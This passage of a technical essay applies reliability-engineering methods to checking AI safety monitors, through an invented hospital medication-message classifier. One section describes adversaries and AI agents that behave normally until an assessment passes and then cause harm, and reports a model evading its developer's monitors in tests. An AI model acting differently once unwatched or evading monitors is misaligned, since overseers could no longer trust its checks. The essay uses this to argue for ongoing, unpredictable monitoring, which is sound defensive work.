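When a control sample fails in a clinical laboratory, staff re-examine patients' results back to the last good control, because a faulty analyzer may already have affected them. By the same rule, a hospital that checks its classifier every 29 days would re-examine about a month of messages.

Suppose the detection rate was 80% for the whole month. The classifier flagged 32 of the 40 unsafe messages and missed eight, which are among the 49,500 unflagged messages. Reading all of those would take 825 hours. If the fault began halfway through the month, the unflagged messages would include only about four misses, and reading them would take just as long.

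The failed check offers clues about where to start. In this invented case, most of the seeded messages that the classifier missed were about children's doses:

| Unflagged messages, in reading order | Number | Unsafe messages among them | Reading time | Reading time per unsafe message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About children's doses | 1,500 | 5 | 25 hours | 5 hours |
| Others with scores just under the threshold | 2,000 | 2 | 33 hours | 17 hours |
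| All the rest | 46,000 | 1 | 767 hours | 767 hours |

Pharmacists who read the first two groups would find seven of the eight unsafe messages in 58 hours. Reading messages at random for the same time would find 0.6 on average. The hospital won't know the real numbers beforehand, but it can update the order as it reads. If pharmacists find nothing unsafe in 500 messages about children's doses, the hospital should move on to another group sooner than planned.

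Within each group, pharmacists should start with patients whom a phone call could still protect, mainly those who received a message in the last few days or are in the middle of a long course of treatment. Advice about a single dose three weeks ago can wait, although the patient should still hear about it. Drugs for which a small error is dangerous, such as insulin and blood thinners, should come before the others.

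Once staff have a working classifier again, they can rescore the whole month's messages with it. If it detects 98% of unsafe messages and flags 1% of safe ones, it will add no more than about 507 flags to those that staff have already judged. Reading them takes at most eight and a half hours and should also find about seven of the eight. If the previous version still works, the hospital can do this on the first day and skip most of the sorted reading. If somebody raised the threshold by mistake, staff don't need to rescore the messages and can just read those with stored scores between the old threshold and the new one.

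The change log may shorten the review. If the failure came with a release of the assistant 12 days before the check, staff need to review about 20,000 messages instead of 50,000. However, the classifier may already have been failing when it last passed. A classifier that has dropped to 90% passes the 89-message check 5% of the time, and a check that contained no messages about a certain drug would have passed a classifier that was already missing them. If the review finds missed messages of the same kind all the way back to the last pass, staff should review earlier messages too.

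They should also check whether the other 19 hospitals have the same fault. A changed threshold may affect only one site, but a bad version of the classifier would affect all 20, and the review would then cover a million messages. In that case it makes sense to rescore all the messages first and have pharmacists read only the new flags.

### Repair and return to service

Staff can look for the cause while the review is under way. The change log is the best place to start, followed by the kinds of message the classifier missed. If the old set of messages still gets the same scores, the classifier probably hasn't changed, and the cause is more likely to be new wording or a new group of patients.

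If a perimeter sensor keeps missing attempts and staff can't find the cause, the NRC draft guide calls for upgrading it to meet the target. The hospitals should do the same by retraining or replacing the classifier.

For sites with the most sensitive material, the NRC guide also calls for at least two trained people to carry out a repair and for the alarm stations to be told when the work starts and ends. For the classifier, a second engineer could approve each change, and the people who review flags should know when the substitute is in use.

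Federal rules require nuclear plants to test security equipment after each repair before putting it back into service. The hospital should likewise keep the substitute in place until the repaired classifier has passed a full check, including the limit on false alarms. That check needs 89 new messages. Staff can add the messages that the classifier missed to the old set they rerun to detect changes.

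If a classifier is exactly at the 90% limit, it has a 5% chance of passing a check after a useless repair. After three useless repairs, each followed by a check, the chance that it has passed at least once is 14%. Engineers should therefore be able to explain what they fixed before they ask for another check.

After a pass, the hospital starts a new performance record. Earlier detections and misses no longer count toward any running total, a cumulative sum chart resets to zero, and the next re-test interval begins that day. The failure stays in the operating records with its cause and probable starting date. NRC staff recommend keeping test records for at least three years.

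## Where reliability methods fit AI monitors and where they fail

The formulas for re-test intervals come from industries that test valves, fire detectors and pipe supports. These formulas assume that failures arrive at a steady rate, units fail independently, tests resemble real dangers, the danger doesn't adapt to the tests, and a repair makes a unit as good as before. Any of these assumptions can be false for an AI monitor, but an operator can check most of them against its own records.

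### Failures at a steady rate

Corrosion, dirt and vibration act on a valve continuously, so engineers can treat its failure rate as roughly constant between installation and old age.

Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are present from the start and cause errors only when certain inputs reach them, as Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If nobody changes the hospital classifier and its traffic stays the same, its detection rate stays the same too, so silent failures should cluster around changes to the classifier or its traffic.

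The hospitals can test this by finding out when each silent failure began. Staff can rescore stored messages with a working classifier and see when it starts flagging messages the monitor missed. With 13 changes a year, the first week after each change adds up to about a quarter of the year. Suppose two years of records show eight silent failures, and six began in those weeks. A steady failure rate would then be an unlikely explanation, because six or more of the eight would begin in those weeks only 0.4% of the time.

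Staff can also count failures per quarter. If y is the number observed in a quarter, μ the number expected and k the number of quarters, the dispersion is

φ = [sum of (y − μ)²/μ] / (k − 1)

At a steady rate, φ is close to 1. Suppose the eight failures fell in eight quarters as 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 1, 3 and 0. Then φ is 2.6, and a steady rate would produce a spread at least this uneven only 1.6% of the time. In their survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) applied the same kind of measure to 479 occasions when test cars in California left self-driving mode. For Waymo's cars, φ was 2.0. The rate of these events per mile seemed to drop by about 2% a month, but chance could explain the drop once the calculation allowed for the uneven months.

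If failures do follow changes, checking after each change reduces unprotected time. Suppose three-quarters of the assumed 0.5 failures a year come with changes, and a hospital moves its 13 yearly checks to the day after each change. It would catch those failures within a day. The other failures would go undetected for about four weeks on average if the changes came at random times, but unprotected time would still fall from 2% to about 1%.

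### Independent failures

Twenty smoke detectors may come from one factory, but each collects its own dust. Engineers therefore treat most of their failures as independent and use a beta factor for the rest. Beta (β) is the share of a unit's failures that come from a cause it shares with other units. It splits the failure rate λ into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first part covers independent failures and the second covers common-cause failures.

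Even for hardware, engineers have underestimated β. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. It suggests values between 11% and 20%, depending on the equipment, whereas the industry's 2013 handbook gave 5% to 7%. In one case, several shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. They shared a hydraulic unit that had just been overhauled, and air had probably remained in its lines.

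Copies of one classifier have much more in common than a shared hydraulic unit. The hospitals can estimate β from their list of events that could cause a silent failure. New releases of the chat assistant account for 0.2 of the 0.5 expected failures a year. These releases reach every hospital, while changes to settings and data feeds are local. If a bad release disables all 20 classifiers, β is 0.2/0.5, or 40%.

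| | β = 0% | β = 40% | β = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures a year in 20 hospitals | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Local failures among them | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Shared events a year, each disabling all 20 classifiers | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one shared event in a year | 0% | 18% | 39% |
| Chance that two years of records allow doubling the interval, although the assumed rate is right | 0.5% | 16% | 37% |

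The last row applies the SINTEF rule for doubling or halving a test interval. With β at 40%, the chance of no shared event in two years is 67%. If none occurs, the chance of nine or fewer local failures, few enough to allow doubling the interval, is 24%. The hospitals would then test half as often because a rare event hadn't happened yet.

Two years of operation in 20 hospitals give 40 hospital-years of evidence about local faults but only two years of evidence about faults the hospitals share. With no shared failures in those two years, the 90% upper limit on the shared failure rate is 1.15 a year, nearly six times the assumed 0.2. A single hospital's two-year record would give the same limit. Lowering it to 0.2 would take 11.5 years without a shared failure.

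To estimate β from their own records, staff need to have recorded the cause of every failure. Hauge and colleagues also asked whether each systematic failure, such as a calibration error, could have affected several units at once, even if it hadn't. This is useful in a small group, where one event can dominate the estimate. If one release disabled five classifiers and three others failed for local reasons, the estimate of β would be 5/8, based on a single shared event.

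The hospitals can also make use of the dependence by spreading their 20 checks evenly over the 29 days, so that one takes place every day and a half. A shared fault that the test messages can reveal would then last about 17 hours on average before some hospital found it, instead of two weeks. With β at 40%, the unprotected time would fall from 2% to 1.2% without any extra scheduled checks. This works only if a failed check at one hospital leads to an immediate check at all the others. The hospitals could also try each release at two sites first, so that a bad release reaches only a tenth of the patients.

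A second classifier from another supplier would probably help, but the hospitals can't multiply the two miss rates to estimate how often both will miss. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program, run on a million test inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, is that some inputs are hard for every version. Suppose two classifiers each miss 30% of the hardest 5% of unsafe messages and 0.5% of the rest. Each misses about 2% overall, so if their errors were independent, both would miss 0.04%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both miss 0.45%, about 11 times as many. Still, *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, finds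 clear evidence that using multiple versions gives some gain over a single version.

### Test cases that resemble real dangers

Closing a shutdown valve tests exactly what it has to do in an emergency, whereas a seeded message tests a monitor only on someone's idea of what the assistant might get wrong. Littlewood and Strigini warned that failure data from testing predict reliability in service only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use, and that nobody knew how to convert results from one environment to another. Results can differ greatly between environments, as they did for the airport screeners, who found fewer items in covert tests than in projected images.

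The hospitals can check whether seeded messages are easier to catch than real ones by comparing their scores. A hospital's classifier flags about 470 unsafe messages a year that staff confirm. If 15% of those score just above the threshold but only 3% of the flagged seeded messages do, the seeded ones are probably too easy. The comparison can't reveal real messages that score near zero, so the hospitals also need cases from a source that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as covert tests.

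If the seeded messages are too easy, pharmacists shouldn't pick new ones by score to make the two groups match, because the test set would then share the classifier's blind spots. Until the groups match, the hospitals should treat the detection rate on seeded messages as an upper estimate.

Researchers disagree about how much deliberately difficult tests can show. Pan and colleagues adapt accelerated testing, in which engineers use harsh conditions to make failures appear sooner. For AI, these conditions might be corrupted inputs or broken tools. A pipe that holds at twice its working pressure will also hold at normal pressure, but Littlewood and Strigini object that software normally has no comparable measure of stress. They regard stress testing mainly as a way to find bugs.

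### A danger that does not adapt

The timing of a gas leak doesn't depend on when the detector was tested, but an intruder might wait until the detector has passed its test. Someone who controls what an AI agent reads might do the same. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, works out how much harm such an adversary can do after a pass.

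The theorem requires an adversary that leaves the system's behavior exactly as it would be without an attack until the system passes. The adversary must also learn of the pass and keep its access, and nobody may inspect the system or withdraw the pass afterward. It can then cause, on average,

v × E[max(n − S, 0)]

harmful events, where E denotes the average, n is the total number of tasks, S is the task at which an unattacked system would pass, and v is the chance of harm in each task once the adversary acts. If a system passes after 10 of 40 tasks and v is 50%, that makes 15 events.

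A corollary covers a fixed number of unchecked tasks, H, after the pass. If p is the normal rate of harm and an unattacked system passes with probability of at least 1 − γ, the adversary can add at least

H(v − p)(1 − γ)

events on average. With 100 tasks, v at 50%, no harm otherwise and a 95% chance of passing, that is 47.5 events. A stricter pass mark doesn't reduce this number if unattacked systems still pass 95% of the time.

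Singh tested the idea with an AI agent doing simulated banking tasks. After each of 48 passed assessments, the agent did the same four tasks with and without the adversary. It violated a security goal in 96 of 192 tasks with the adversary and in none of the 191 completed tasks without it. Keeping the date of the pass secret may not be enough, because a language model given only noisy hints could often infer that the assessment was over.

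In 48 further runs of 24 tasks each, continued monitoring with a sequential test reduced violations by 68%, from 12.00 to 3.81 per run, even though the adversary knew the test's rule and saw its current value. The test tracked outcomes and could stop the agent permanently. It was similar to the fair bets in anytime-valid tests, but it spread its stake over many possible violation rates. It raised no false alarms in 48 runs without an active adversary.

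Part of that reduction came from the agent completing only 12.21 tasks per run instead of 24. Violations per completed task fell from 0.50 to 0.31, or about 38%. The test also included a trustworthy report of whether each task had ended in a violation. The hospitals have no such report for unflagged messages, so they would have to rely on seeded cases and samples.

Past records can't rule out a patient adversary, because they look the same as a safe system's records until the adversary acts. The operator has to judge from the setting whether anyone has a reason to evade the monitor. Someone at the rail yard does. The hospital assistant isn't trying to get past the classifier, but GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors in tests when instructed to, which is a reason to revisit that judgment with each release.

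Operators who expect evasion should check at unpredictable times, seed test cases continuously and keep the power to stop the system even after a pass. If each day has a 1 in 29 chance of a check, an adversary can't pause just before the next one. But the average time between an ordinary fault and the next check is then 29 days, compared with 14.5 days when checks run at fixed 29-day intervals.

### Repairs that restore the monitor

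Unlike replacing a worn seal, which returns a valve to a known condition, retraining a classifier may change its score for every message. According to Littlewood and Strigini, most models of software repair assume that each fix works, or average out the effects of fixes that make things worse. A bad fix can add a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it can make the software.

The hospitals can check for this by running an old test set through both versions, leaving out any messages that engineers used for retraining. Suppose the repaired classifier catches four messages that the old one missed but misses 12 that the old one caught. If each of these 16 changes were equally likely to be a new catch or a new miss, 12 or more would be new misses only 4% of the time. Staff should also check whether the new misses are all of one kind, such as drug interactions.

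Repairs can also improve software beyond its original state, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system whose engineers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 time units, while the total testing time rose from 22 to 70 times that estimate. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later repairs remove rarer faults and improve reliability less.

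Pan and colleagues treat every retraining or policy change as a repair and want engineers to compare failure rates before and after it. This approach is sound, but a hospital with 0.5 failures a year would need years of data for a meaningful comparison. Until then, it has to rely on the full check after each repair.

Some evidence from before a change may still count. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites methods that use a vehicle's safe operation before a change as evidence about the changed vehicle's safety, if the assessor can justify assuming that the change was an improvement. For a retrained classifier, that assumption is hard to justify without re-testing.

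### How rare a failure testing can rule out

Even if all five assumptions held, testing could not show that failures are extremely rare. Two papers made this point in 1993 about software in aircraft and other systems on which lives depend. One of them, by Butler and Finelli, considered a requirement that a system have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing in ten hours. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies tested together would take an average of about 114 years to produce one.

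Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that software which has worked for a time t₀ will work for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, an observer can give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. To give it an even chance of running a billion hours without a failure, the observer must first see it run for a billion hours without one.

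The hospitals need only 89 test messages because their 90% limit is far from this region. But if a hospital wanted to show that its classifier misses no more than one unsafe message in ten years, or one in 4,800, it would need about 14,400 test messages without a miss. A pharmacist would need 2,400 hours to write them at ten minutes each, and a single wrong label could invalidate the result.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that their basic message was still valid. They added that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but that the doubt had shifted to the test setup and the method for judging which answers are right. They also said they had never set a fixed numerical limit, though some readers believed they had. How much an assessor can show depends on the system and the available evidence.

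Later work uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculate the least favorable result consistent with those beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves this problem for the probability that software will handle its next demands without a failure.

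The same principle works for a pass mark. Suppose a hospital has grounds to be θ confident that its classifier detects at least 98% of unsafe messages, and it says nothing else about the detection rate. The classifier then catches all n test messages. In the least favorable case, the good possibilities all lie at exactly 98% and the others just below 90%, so the hospital's confidence that the rate is at least 90% is

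θ × 0.98ⁿ / (θ × 0.98ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.90ⁿ)

With 29 messages, the formula gives 75% if θ is 20%, 92% if θ is 50%, and 99% if θ is 90%. It shows how the result depends on the earlier belief, θ, but it can't justify that belief.

Salako and Muhammad stress that beliefs that are conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another. They also report earlier findings that slight dependence between test results can matter a great deal. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the approach to tests that may be correlated.

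Records that count failures without giving their type can also lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in their study of a vehicle's safety monitor. For example, a hospital log with four errors in 50,000 messages gives an error rate of 0.008%, but if only 40 messages were unsafe and all four errors were misses, the monitor detected only 90% of the unsafe messages.

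### The case for carrying the methods over

Pan and colleagues are more optimistic about reliability engineering as a whole. They argue that engineers can start with established statistical methods, which still work if the engineer defines a failure, states the operating conditions, records exposure and treats evidence as expired once a relevant part of the system changes. Exposure can be miles, hours of work or, for the hospitals, messages.

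Vehicle data show why exposure, in this case miles driven, matters. Waymo reported more exits from self-driving mode than Zoox, a smaller company (224 versus 58), but its rate per 1,000 miles was lower (0.08 versus 0.59).

This view conflicts less with the 1993 papers than it first appears. Butler and Finelli object to claims of one failure in a billion hours, whereas ordinary testing can support an operator's claim of a 90% detection rate. The survey is weaker on failure rates. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that no public collection of field records links AI agents' failures to how much the agents were used, and that most of the recent agent studies are preprints based on simulated tasks or invented faults. Operators can therefore use the methods now, but they have to supply their own failure rates.

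| Borrowed practice | Does it transfer? | Change needed, or reason it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pass marks such as 30 out of 30, or 89 with four misses allowed | As it is | – |
| Sequential tests and cumulative sum charts | As it is | – |
| Separate operability and performance checks | As it is | – |
| Laboratory practice of spacing checks by cases handled | With a change | Add a maximum number of days |
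| Seeded cases, as in airport baggage screening | With a change | Compare their scores with those of real cases and replace those that are too easy |
| Interval from half the failure rate times the interval | With a change | Add a check after each change |
| SINTEF rule for doubling or halving the interval | With a change | Judge shared failures by calendar years, not by total monitor-years |
| Beta factor | With a change | Estimate it from the causes of the operator's own failures |
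| Return to service after a repair | With a change | Run a full check, and compare old and new versions on old cases |
| Accelerated testing | With a change | Use it to find weaknesses, not to estimate the detection rate |
| Failure rates from equipment databases | No | They describe wear and damage, not changes to software and data |
| Fixed intervals such as seven days or 36 months | No | They reflect guard rounds and plant shutdowns |
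| NRC table for snubber inspections | No | It judges many separate units, while copies of one classifier can all fail together |
| Multiplying the miss rates of two monitors | No | Both tend to miss the same hard cases |
| One pass followed by unchecked operation | No | The system can change, and an adversary can wait |
| Proof of extremely rare failures by testing alone | No | It would take too many cases, as it does for other software |
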